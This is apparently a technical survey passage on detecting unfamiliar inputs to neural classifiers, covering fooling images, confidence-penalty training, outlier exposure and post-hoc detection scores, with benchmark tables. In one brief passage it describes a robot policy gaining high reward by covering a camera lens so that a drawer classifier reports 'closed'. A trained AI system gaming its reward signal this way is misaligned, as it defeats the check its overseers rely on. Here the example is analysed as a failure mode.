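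Suppose the biases of a cat-dog classifier give "cat" a lead of 1.1 logits over "dog", which alone would make the probability of "cat" 75%. On familiar photographs, the features raise or lower that lead by 5, and the classifier returns 99.8% cat or 98% dog. If the features of an unusual picture change the lead by only 0.5 in either direction, the probability of "cat" stays between 65% and 83%.

Kang and colleagues also analyzed a simplified case mathematically, using deep ReLU networks with two classes and inputs of limited size. They showed that training pushes each layer's weights toward responding almost entirely to a single direction. If an input's features have little component along that direction in any layer, the final output is small. They hypothesize, but don't prove, that this happens with unfamiliar inputs, and their measurements support the hypothesis.

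#### Using the default output

A designer can choose the loss so that the constant prediction is cautious. Kang and colleagues tested this with a task that gives a reward of +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. They trained a network to predict the reward of each option. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so a network that reverts to constant predictions outputs −3.5 for every class and 0 for declining. It should therefore decline more often as inputs become more unusual. It did so on four datasets, and it earned more reward on unusual inputs than a standard classifier, which never declined because declining was never the correct label in its training data.

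The same tendency can also work against a designer. If 80% of the drawer classifier's training photographs showed a closed drawer, its output on strange camera views would drift toward an 80% probability of "closed", and the robot would receive a high reward for covering the lens.

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. They altered handwritten digits with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. Although the altered digits were more unusual than the originals, the predictions moved away from the constant and the features were larger in every layer. The researchers suggest that the optimization makes an input's features align better with the weights.

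The other exception involved no search. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs predicted higher ages when the images contained scattered random pixels, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. So an accidental distortion can also strengthen the features a network relies on.

### How this fits with the ReLU theorem

These results are compatible with the theorem that scaling up almost any input eventually brings a ReLU network's confidence to 100%. Both can be understood by comparing the features' contribution to the output with that of the network's constant biases. Multiplying an input by a growing factor increases the features' contribution in proportion while the biases stay the same, so the features eventually outweigh them, however weak they were at first. Blurring an image or redrawing it as a sketch changes its pattern but leaves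 the pixel values in their normal range, and this usually weakens the features.

In the cat-dog example, if the unusual picture's contribution of 0.5 grows in proportion to the scale of the input, scaling the picture up 20 times raises that contribution to 10, and the classifier becomes nearly certain. The two results are compatible, because Kang and colleagues' proof assumes inputs of limited size, while the theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. "Far from the training data" can describe either kind of change, so you can't tell from the phrase alone whether confidence will rise or fall.

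### Confident errors that remain

A classifier can be less confident on unfamiliar inputs on average and still make many confident errors. Hein and colleagues measured this on a network trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles. Its mean confidence was 0.95 on test images, 0.80 on photographed house numbers, and 0.76 on CIFAR-100, which contains other kinds of objects and animals. The right confidence for a house number is 0.10 for each of the ten classes, so the network's confidence fell much less than it should have. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers (the FPR95).

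Li and colleagues found a similar problem on a larger scale. Across 14 ImageNet classifiers, confidence and other scores computed from the logits had an average FPR95 of over 60%.

In many of these errors, as in the cat-dog classifier's confident answer for an airplane, the unfamiliar input has features that separate the known classes. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, since fur or legs would separate either animal from vehicles. The same researchers found that ImageNet classifiers gave photographs of striped textures about the same range of confidence as they gave familiar images. Under the mechanism above, such inputs keep the features strong, so the network never falls back on its constants.

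Inputs met by chance also produce a limited range of errors. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) reports that a CIFAR-10 classifier given ordinary handwritten digits rarely predicted one particular class of its ten, so a person who wanted that prediction might have to try many digits. By deliberately altering unfamiliar images, the researchers could make the classifier predict, with high confidence, any class they chose.

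### Fooling images

For inputs met by chance, the relevant quantity is an average. For searched inputs, it is a maximum:

- by chance: the mean of c(x) over inputs x drawn from a distribution p
- by search: the largest c(x) among the inputs x in a set S

Here c(x) is the classifier's confidence, p describes the unfamiliar inputs that happen to arrive, and S contains all the inputs that the search can reach. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives 10% confidence to every image except one in a million, to which it gives 100%. Its mean confidence is 10.00009%, close to the ideal 10%, but a perfect search would still find an image with 100% confidence. Real searches are imperfect, so the highest confidence they find is a lower bound on the maximum. A policy trained on a classifier's score carries out such a search, even if nobody intended it to.

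*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) showed early on how much a search can find. The search used an evolutionary algorithm that kept the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. In every round, it picked one of these images, changed it at random, and used the network to score the result. The new image replaced the stored image for any class in which it scored higher. One version changed pixels individually, starting from random noise. The other changed a small program that computes each pixel's color from its position, which tends to produce patterns with symmetry and repetition.

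Against a network trained on MNIST digits, both versions of the search found images that no person would recognize as digits but that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, the version that changed individual pixels reached a median confidence of only 21.59% across the 1,000 classes after 20,000 rounds, although 45 classes reached at least 99%. The version that produced regular patterns reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. A third method, which followed the gradient of a class's probability with respect to the pixels, also produced mostly unrecognizable images with 99.99% confidence.

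Many patterns contained a detail typical of the class. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the search only has to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, not the whole object. When they removed some copies of a repeated element, confidence often dropped slightly, so adding more buttons than any real remote control has can raise confidence.

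The errors were partly specific to the network under attack. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to about 64% of the images, but both were more than 99% confident on only 6%. A search against the averaged outputs of three different networks still reached 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

#### Later networks

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated these experiments on the original network, AlexNet, and on two later ones, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They also introduced a simpler search, which starts with a black image and repeatedly sets a randomly chosen color value of one random pixel to a new random level, keeping the change only if the target class's probability rises. The table gives the median confidence over all 1,000 classes and the number of queries each search was allowed per class.

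| Search | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual pixels | 8,000 | 25.9% | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Individual pixels | 50,000 | 99.9% | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| Regular patterns | 2,000 | 90.8% | 51.6% | 79.5% |
| Regular patterns | 50,000 | 99.2% | 81.8% | 92.4% |
| One pixel at a time from black | 50,000 | 96.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |

The one-pixel search changed less than 4% of the pixels, so its images are almost entirely black. The transformer was the easiest network to fool in most of the tests, even though it is the newest of the three and the best at classifying ordinary images. None of the three is current as of 2026, so the results don't show how the latest models would do. But they don't suggest that better accuracy removes the problem.

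AlexNet's rise from 26% to 99.9% came entirely from a longer search. The 2014 result for individual pixels mostly reflected the short search, although it looked like partial resistance. A low score after a failed search is therefore weak evidence that no high-scoring input exists.

#### Retraining on the images that fooled the network

Nguyen and colleagues added the fooling images to the training set as a separate class. They did this 15 times for MNIST, running a new search after each round, and the search still found images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. Retraining worked better for ImageNet, where it lowered the median confidence for regular patterns from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retrained network had apparently learned to recognize the style of these patterns. It also put 45 of 70 recognizable pictures made with the same kind of program into the fooling class.

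When Gupta and colleagues retrained their three networks, confidence in regular patterns fell by only a few percentage points for AlexNet and ViT-B/16 and rose for ResNet-50. They retrained only the last layer, which may explain why retraining worked less well than in 2014. ResNet-50 became resistant to the search over individual pixels, with median confidence falling from 79.5% to 2.6%. But the one-pixel search, given three times its earlier budget, reached 99.7% on the same retrained network, so training against the results of one search can leave a network vulnerable to another.

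### Noise and searched noise

Fooling images are hard to compare with inputs met by chance because they are built from scratch, with no limit on how far the search can go. Hein and colleagues made a closer comparison by starting from noise images and letting a search change them only slightly. Half of the noise images were training photographs with the pixels shuffled, and half were uniform random noise. They then smoothed all the images and stretched the contrast to the full range. The search took 200 small steps in the direction that raised confidence. It kept every pixel value within 0.3 of its starting value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the results still looked like noise.

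The researchers compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with two networks, CEDA and ACET, that they trained to give low confidence on noise. The table gives each network's mean confidence.

| Inputs | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
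| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Searched noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

The ordinary network is less confident on noise than on real test images, but it nearly always gives noise found by search higher confidence than the test images (the AUROC for telling the two apart is 0.035).

CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation) adds noise images to the training data and penalizes confidence on them. Its loss is

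(1/N) Σ_i L_CE(x_i, y_i) + λ · E_z[max_k log p_k(z)]

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on N labeled photographs. In the second term, z is a random noise image, p_k(z) is the probability the network assigns to class k, and E_z is the average over noise images. The logarithm of the largest probability is 0 when one class has probability 1 and −2.3 when all ten classes are equally probable, so minimizing it pushes the network toward 10% confidence on noise. Hein and colleagues set λ to 1 and used equal numbers of photographs and noise images.

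This worked perfectly on ordinary noise but failed on noise found by search, where mean confidence was 0.985. A simplified calculation shows how both can be true. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose a two-class network gives a noise image equal probabilities, and changing any one number by 0.3 shifts the difference between the two classes' logits by 0.003. If the directions of the changes are random, they mostly cancel out, and the difference is typically about 0.003 × √3,072 = 0.17, which gives a confidence of 54%. A search can choose every direction to favor the same class, which makes the difference 0.003 × 3,072 = 9.2 and the confidence 99.99%. Every number changes by 0.3 in both images, but random sampling during training will almost never produce an image like the second.

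Real networks are close enough to linear over such distances for the effect to matter. Nguyen and colleagues cite related work that attributes large regions of high confidence to networks' locally linear behavior combined with their high-dimensional inputs.

ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training) puts the search inside the training loss:

(1/N) Σ_i L_CE(x_i, y_i) + λ · E_z[max_u max_k log p_k(u)]

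where u ranges over all images within 0.3 of z in every pixel. At each training step, the computer first runs a 40-step search for the image near z on which the network is most confident, and then adjusts the weights to lower the confidence there. Mean confidence on searched noise fell to 0.112, even though the search used for testing was five times as long. Test error did not suffer (8.44%, compared with 8.87% for the ordinary network).

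The results on other datasets agree, except on MNIST, where CEDA alone lowered the confidence on noise found by search to 0.102, so training on the worst cases was unnecessary. On the house-number dataset, that confidence was 0.946 with CEDA and 0.101 with ACET.

ACET protected mostly against noise. Its confidence on CIFAR-100 images was 0.764, the same as the ordinary network's. When the researchers searched for alterations to CIFAR-10 test photographs that would cause misclassification, ACET's mean confidence on the resulting images was 0.63, compared with the ordinary network's 1.00. However, ACET's confidence scores barely separated these images from unaltered ones, with an AUROC of 0.51.

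*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports the same contrast for 14 newer classifiers. Confidence detected ordinary unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.890 on house numbers and 0.853 on CIFAR-100. On familiar images that a search had altered, the AUROC was 0.370 when each pixel could change by 2 of its 255 levels, 0.105 with 4 levels, and 0.023 with 8. An AUROC below 0.5 means that confidence was usually higher on the altered images than on the originals, and this happened more often as the allowed change grew.

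Another detector in that study did much better, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.94. It measured how far the network's internal features moved under small changes to the image. However, the search had targeted only the classifier, so the test doesn't show how well the detector would do against a search that targeted both.

### Training on real outliers

Noise has little in common with most of the unfamiliar images that a classifier meets. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used real images instead. Outlier exposure trains a classifier on its usual labeled data together with a large, varied collection of unrelated examples, on which it should give every class the same probability. The loss is

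E[−log p_y(x)] + λ · E[−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x′)]

where x is a labeled example with class y, x′ is an outlier, and K is the number of classes. With ten classes, the outlier term is 2.30 when all the probabilities are equal. It rises to 4.15 when one class has 91% and the others 1% each. Like CEDA's penalty, it is smallest when the probabilities are equal, so the main difference between the methods is where the outliers come from.

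For their CIFAR-10 classifier, Hendrycks and colleagues took outliers from a collection of 80 million small web images, after removing those that also appear in CIFAR, and tested on other datasets. At a threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar images, the share of familiar images wrongly flagged fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. Exposure to outliers also helped with text. For a classifier of newsgroup posts, training with sentences from Wikipedia raised the AUROC from 82.7% to 97.7%.

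Some of this learning carried over to quite different inputs. A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers became better at detecting emojis and letters. Photographs distorted with noise were poor outliers because the classifier quickly memorized the distortion and got no better at detecting anything else.

#### How much depends on the outliers

*AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared outlier exposure with ordinary training on the OpenOOD benchmark. The table gives the FPR95 (here, the share of unfamiliar images accepted) for ordinary training, then for outlier exposure.

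| Familiar images | Outliers used in training | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, 597 classes | 48.2% → 19.8% | 31.7% → 13.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, 597 classes | 54.8% → 30.7% | 58.7% → 54.8% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | ImageNet, the other 800 classes | 54.8% → 52.6% | 35.4% → 35.2% |

The gains are large for near-OOD images on both CIFAR datasets and very small on ImageNet. This may be because the near-OOD tests for CIFAR include classes from Tiny ImageNet. These classes don't overlap with the training outliers, but the pictures come from the same kind of source, so a network can do well partly by recognizing the source. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that detectors trained with outliers from another dataset tend to overfit the differences between datasets. In the ImageNet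 test, the familiar images and the outliers come from the same collection, so this shortcut isn't available.

Li and colleagues found that exposure to Tiny ImageNet improved a CIFAR-10 classifier's detection of most kinds of new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look little like photographs. The exposure also reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar images. In another experiment, they trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class for everything else. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the third class but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more similar to porcupines than to cups.

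Good outliers can also be hard to get. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of detecting faults in industrial machines from their sound. Recordings of normal operation are plentiful, but machines rarely break down, so recordings of faults are few and not very varied. For translation from a less widely spoken language, a large and varied collection of outlier text may not exist.

Researchers have therefore tried to improve the outliers they have. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lists several approaches, including selecting outliers close to the boundary of the familiar data, blending them with familiar images, altering them with a search, and generating new ones with an image model. These don't always help. In Wan and colleagues' tests, a method that blends outliers with familiar images accepted 51.5% of near-OOD images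 on CIFAR-10, compared with 19.8% for plain outlier exposure. Two methods that generate harder outliers did better on far-OOD images for CIFAR-100, accepting 45% and 47%, compared with 55% for plain outlier exposure.

Wan and colleagues argue that the equal-probability target is part of the problem because it forces the network to treat all classes alike, which discards information about which classes an image resembles. A school bus, for example, is more like a truck than a cat. Their method instead uses a softened version of the network's own prediction as the target. It lowered the share of far-OOD images accepted on CIFAR-100 from 54.8% to 46.1%, but the other five improvements were between 0.6 and 2.5 percentage points.

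#### Searching near an outlier

Outlier exposure lowers confidence on the outliers in the training set and on similar ones. Like CEDA, it trains without searching for inputs that raise confidence, and both methods are vulnerable to such a search. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) reports that searching within a small distance of an outlier image can find inputs on which the classifier is again overconfident. The paper's remedy is ACET with real images instead of noise.

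ACET's training search may miss the worst case, so a low result doesn't guarantee low confidence on every nearby image. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, replaced the search with a calculation called interval bound propagation. It treats each pixel as a range of values and computes, layer by layer, the range of each unit's possible outputs. The ranges for the logits give an upper limit on confidence for every image within the allowed distance, and training lowers this limit directly. The limit may be higher than the true maximum, but no search within that distance can find an image whose confidence exceeds it. Bitterwolf and colleagues obtained useful limits even for kinds of outliers that were absent from training, without much loss of accuracy. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for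 free* offers a similar guarantee with a method meant to leave performance on familiar images unchanged.

These guarantees apply within a fixed distance of a given outlier. The one-pixel search by Gupta and colleagues had no distance limit and could move as far from its black starting image as its budget allowed.

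## Scores used to detect unfamiliar inputs

Outlier exposure and ACET retrain a classifier to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Most detectors are instead post-hoc, meaning they leave the trained network unchanged and compute a single score from its logits or internal features. They work on a network that someone else has trained, they don't change any predicted class, and most need no examples of unfamiliar inputs.

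### A score and a threshold

A detector gives each input x a score S(x), which is higher for inputs that look more normal, and accepts the input if S(x) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold. To set τ, an engineer can score 10,000 held-out familiar images, sort the scores, and put the threshold just above the 500th lowest, so that 95% of the images pass. This method requires no unfamiliar images, but it doesn't measure how many of them will pass.

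How often a rejection is correct also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, which AUROC and FPR95 don't take into account. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) treats the inputs to a deployed classifier as a mixture with an unknown share of unfamiliar ones. Suppose that share is 1%, and the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs and 30% of unfamiliar ones. Out of 10,000 inputs, it rejects 70 unfamiliar ones and 495 familiar ones, so about seven in eight rejections are false alarms.

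### Scores from the logits

The oldest score for neural networks is the maximum softmax probability, which is simply the classifier's confidence:

S(x) = max_k p_k(x)

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline in 2016, and *SABRE* (2026) describes it as still the most cited. It costs nothing, because the classifier computes it anyway. The maximum logit, max_k z_k, is just as cheap and skips the softmax. The energy score, from 2020, uses all the logits:

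E(x) = −log Σ_k e^z_k

Lower energy means a more normal input, so the detector uses −E(x) as its score. The table compares the three scores on two inputs to a three-class network.

| Score | Logits (10, 6, 5) | Logits (2, −2, −3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Maximum logit | 10 | 2 |
| Energy | −10.02 | −2.02 |

The second set of logits is the first with 8 subtracted from each. Softmax ignores a constant added to every logit, so the probabilities are identical, but the energy rises by exactly 8. The three scores are linked by

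log(max_k p_k) = max_k z_k + E(x)

which for the first input is 10 − 10.02 = −0.02, the logarithm of 0.976. When one class dominates, the energy is therefore almost the same as the maximum logit with its sign reversed.

The energy score is useful if unfamiliar images produce weak features and thus low logits. But training doesn't directly constrain the overall level of the logits, so how well that level separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs varies between networks. On some networks, energy does worse than plain confidence.

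GEN (2023), a later logit score, sums p_k^γ · (1 − p_k)^γ over the most probable classes, where γ is a small positive number. The sum is small when one class has nearly all the probability and larger when many classes share it.

#### ODIN

ODIN, from 2017, changes both the temperature and the input before reading the confidence. It computes the softmax probabilities at a high temperature T, often 1,000, and finds the direction in which each pixel would have to change to raise the probability of the predicted class ŷ. It then moves every pixel by a small amount ε in that direction and takes the maximum probability of the altered image:

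x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log p_ŷ(x; T))

S(x) = max_k p_k(x̃; T)

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) explain in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* that altering images this way tends to raise the classifier's confidence more on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between them. The method requires a backward pass through the network to find the directions in which to change the image, and a second forward pass to score the altered image.

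Temperature never changes which class an input gets, but it can change which of two inputs looks more normal. At a very high temperature, the maximum probability is approximately

1/K + (z_max − z_mean) / (K · T)

so the ranking depends on how far the top logit is above the average logit. For logits of (10, 6, 5), that lead is 3. For logits of (10, 7, −2), it is 5, so the second input looks more normal to ODIN. At the usual temperature of 1, the order is reversed, with confidences of 0.976 and 0.953, because only the closest competitor matters much.

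### Scores from the features

The features φ(x) are the inputs to the network's last layer. For ImageNet, ResNet-50 computes 1,000 logits from 2,048 features, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any logit. An unfamiliar image can differ from all the training images along these directions, and no score computed from the logits would detect that difference.

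#### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis detector (2018) treats each class as a cloud of points in feature space. Before deployment, it runs the training images through the network and records the mean feature vector μ_c of each class, along with one covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary within classes. For a new input it computes

M(x) = min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

and rejects the input if this is too large. The matrix Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for less in directions where the training features vary a lot. For example, suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0), with a variance of 4 along the first feature and 0.25 along the second. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the mean in ordinary terms, but their scores are 4/4 = 1 and 4/0.25 = 16.

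*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Mahalanobis distance score assumes each class's features form a roughly Gaussian cloud, with similar spread across classes, which may not hold for deep features. Two variants are meant to make the score more reliable. Relative Mahalanobis distance (2021) subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features, so that only deviations specific to the nearest class count. Mahalanobis++ (2025) first scales every feature vector to length 1.

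With C classes and D features, computing the formula directly takes about C · D² multiplications, or 4 billion per image for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) reports 64.7 milliseconds per image for a relative version of Mahalanobis++ on that network, compared with 0.59 for GEN. Both times include running the network. Much of the extra time may be avoidable because all the classes share Σ. A program can multiply the features by Σ^(−1/2) once and then compute ordinary distances to the class means, which takes about 6 million multiplications per image.

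#### Nearest training examples

The nearest-neighbor detector (2022) makes no assumption about the shape of the clouds. It stores the feature vectors of the training images, scaled to length 1, and scores a new input by the distance to the k-th closest:

S(x) = −‖φ(x) − φ_(k)‖

Measuring the distance to the k-th nearest training image instead of the nearest makes the score less sensitive to a single odd image. The score can fit clusters of any shape, but the detector has to store and search the training images' feature vectors. For ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, with 2,048 features each, these vectors take up about 10 gigabytes. The stored vectors also need updating whenever the training data change.

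### Combining features and logits

Virtual-logit matching, or ViM (2022), adds an imaginary class for "unfamiliar" to a trained classifier. It uses the training features to find the main directions in which they vary, and measures the length r(x) of the part of φ(x) that lies outside those directions. Multiplying this length by a constant α gives the virtual logit, and the score is the softmax probability of the imaginary class:

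p_0(x) = e^(α·r(x)) / (e^(α·r(x)) + Σ_k e^z_k)

The constant α is chosen so that, on training images, the virtual logit is on average as large as the highest real logit. A high p_0 means the input is probably unfamiliar.

Suppose two inputs each have a virtual logit of 4. The first has real logits (10, 6, 5), so its p_0 is 0.002 and it is easily accepted as familiar. The second has real logits (2, −2, −3), so its p_0 is 0.88. The first input's p_0 would also reach 0.88 if its virtual logit rose to 12. ViM thus responds both to low real logits and to features that point in unusual directions. Its extra class needs no retraining, unlike those that Vernekar and colleagues and Rashid and colleagues trained, and adds one matrix multiplication at test time.

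### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting weights. On familiar inputs, the labels push them all toward the same answer. On unfamiliar ones nothing does, so they may disagree. One common measure of disagreement uses entropy, H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally probable. For M networks with predictions p_1 to p_M and average prediction p̄, the disagreement is

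D(x) = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m)

Suppose two networks that classify images as cats or dogs both return 50/50 for a blurry photograph. Each network's prediction and their average all have an entropy of 0.69, so the disagreement is 0. If one network is 99% sure that an airplane is a cat and the other is 99% sure that it is a dog, the average is again 50/50, but each network's own entropy is only 0.06, and the disagreement is 0.64. Disagreement can therefore separate label uncertainty from novelty even when the average prediction is the same.

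It fails if both networks are 99% sure that the airplane is a cat, since the disagreement is then 0 again. Separately trained networks learn from the same images and may pick up the same misleading features. An ensemble of five also takes five times the computation for training and for every prediction. Most comparisons of post-hoc detectors leave ensembles out, because they require more than one trained network. (Ensembles of reward models apply the same idea to scores instead of classes.)

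### How the scores compare

*Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compared 18 post-hoc detectors on three ImageNet classifiers. The near-OOD images came from SSB-Hard and NINCO, two collections of new classes that resemble known ones, and the far-OOD images from collections of plants, textures, and miscellaneous objects. The table gives AUROC and then FPR95, both in percent, for ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The paper's code builds on the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, so its FPR95 is presumably also the share of familiar images wrongly rejected.

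| Detector | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum probability | 76.0 / 65.7 | 85.2 / 51.5 | 73.5 / 81.9 | 86.0 / 51.7 |
| Maximum logit | 76.5 / 67.9 | 89.6 / 38.2 | 68.3 / 92.3 | 83.5 / 79.2 |
| Energy | 75.9 / 68.6 | 89.5 / 38.4 | 62.4 / 93.2 | 79.0 / 85.4 |
| GEN | 76.9 / 65.3 | 89.8 / 35.6 | 76.3 / 70.8 | 91.4 / 32.2 |
| ASH | 78.2 / 63.3 | 95.7 / 19.5 | 53.2 / 94.4 | 51.6 / 96.8 |
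| Mahalanobis | 55.4 / 85.4 | 74.1 / 63.0 | 79.0 / 66.1 | 92.7 / 29.9 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 76.7 / 65.3 | 86.2 / 41.8 | 80.0 / 65.7 | 92.6 / 28.8 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 74.7 / 69.1 | 95.1 / 20.4 | 79.9 / 65.6 | 93.3 / 24.9 |
| Nearest neighbors | 68.6 / 74.2 | 90.3 / 34.3 | 73.9 / 70.7 | 90.7 / 32.3 |
| ViM | 72.0 / 71.3 | 92.6 / 24.9 | 77.0 / 73.6 | 92.9 / 29.2 |

ASH, which removes or rescales some of the features before computing the energy, is the best detector in the table on ResNet-50. On the transformer it is about as good as random guessing (AUROC 50%, FPR95 95%). On far-OOD images, energy beats plain confidence for ResNet-50 but is much worse for the transformer. The original Mahalanobis detector shows the opposite pattern, failing on ResNet-50 but not on the transformer. Scaling its features to length 1 fixes most of this failure, which suggests that the length of the feature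 vectors caused it.

Near-OOD images are hard for all 18 detectors. On each of the three networks, the best one reached an AUROC of 78% to 80%, with an FPR95 of 63% to 66%. On far-OOD images, the best AUROC was 93% to 96%, with an FPR95 of 20% to 25%. A few detectors outside this comparison do somewhat better on near-OOD images. Yahiaoui and colleagues list an AUROC of 81.4% for SCALE, a successor to ASH, on ResNet-50. Their own method, which records the range of values each feature takes on training images and counts how many ranges a new input exceeds, reached 83.0% on Swin-T, another transformer.

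Shin and Kim attribute the gap to the features that each kind of image activates. A far-OOD image mostly fails to activate the features typical of its predicted class, while a near-OOD image activates them about as strongly as a familiar one does. They therefore look for unusual combinations of those features. They pick 16 typical directions in feature space for each class and measure the Mahalanobis distance within those directions only, using the class's own covariance. Adding this distance to an existing score, at half weight, improved near-OOD AUROC for all 18 detectors on all seven networks they tried. Even then, no detector exceeded 82% on the three main networks.

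ODIN, which isn't in the table, was a clear improvement in 2017 but is no longer a safe default. Yahiaoui and colleagues report that on ImageNet with ResNet-50, its far-OOD AUROC was 89.5%, compared with 85.2% for plain confidence, but its near-OOD AUROC was 74.8%, compared with 76.0%. On CIFAR-10, it did worse than plain confidence on both near-OOD and far-OOD images.

#### The effect of training

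Two networks with the same architecture can also need different detectors. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with different recipes. The kind of unfamiliar image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of network and detector explained 21%, far more than either the network or the detector did alone.

Krumpl and colleagues found that average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images rose with classifier accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the standard ResNet-50, and then declined slightly. Training recipes that raise accuracy further often blend training images or soften their labels, which compresses the features and narrows the range of the top logits. ASH and SCALE, which depend on unusually strong activations, did best on networks trained in the standard way and varied widely on the others. For networks trained with newer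 recipes, the researchers suggest distance-based or statistical scores, which were more stable.

Maximum probability distinguished familiar images that a network classified correctly from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but this fell to 67.7% for familiar images that the network misclassified. For nearest neighbors, the figures were 89.1% and 84.0%. For GRAM, which uses correlations between features in many layers, both were 89.7%. Many of the images that a confidence score rejects as unfamiliar are therefore familiar ones that are hard to classify. Researchers also dispute whether such scores can measure novelty at all.

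#### Cost and other kinds of data

A detector can do well on these benchmarks with little computation. Pasarkar and Dieng's score estimates how much a new image would add to the diversity of each class's features, and keeps only the main direction of variation for each class. Averaged over three ImageNet networks, its AUROC was 75.2% on SSB-Hard and 96.7% on a set of plant photographs, compared with 72.6% and 95.3% for the relative version of Mahalanobis++. The score took 0.78 milliseconds per image on ResNet-50 and did about as well when fitted to 1% of the training images.

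Success on images may not carry over to other data. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for networks that predict the properties of materials, tested the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor detectors on groups of materials held out from training. The average AUROC stayed within about 0.05 of the 0.5 expected from guessing. In one of these tests, the network's predictions were no less accurate on the held-out materials, so those materials may not have been very unfamiliar to it.

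### Unfamiliar images from inside ImageNet

Most benchmarks take familiar images from ImageNet and unfamiliar ones from another collection, so a detector can do well by recognizing the style of the collection. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) removed this shortcut by taking both kinds of image from the ImageNet validation set.

Two annotators independently checked 2,597 images that an earlier relabeling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, either because none seemed to fit or because its annotators were uncertain. For each image, they used a language model's description, a reverse image search, and examples of the most similar ImageNet classes. A third annotator joined them when they disagreed. They kept an image only if they could name what it showed and no ImageNet class was visible anywhere in it. This left 655 images of 522 kinds of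 things. One image, which ImageNet had labeled an electric ray, shows a Denison barb, a small striped fish.

The researchers tested 21 detectors on eight classifiers. The table gives the best results for the most accurate classifier, EVA02-L, on this benchmark and five others. FPR95 here is the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts as familiar.

| Unfamiliar images | FPR95 | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
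| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% | 98.8% |
| NINCO | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| SSB-Hard | 33.1% | 92.7% |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% | 83.3% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 84.2% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they use whichever detector did best on each dataset and measure, which nobody could know in advance. The lowest share of new images accepted by any pairing of classifier and detector was 64.4%, for DINOv3, a network with 6.7 billion parameters, combined with relative Mahalanobis distance on features scaled to length 1. For ResNet-50, the lowest share was 80.2%. With 655 images, sampling error could shift these numbers by almost four percentage points, which is much less than the gap to the other benchmarks.

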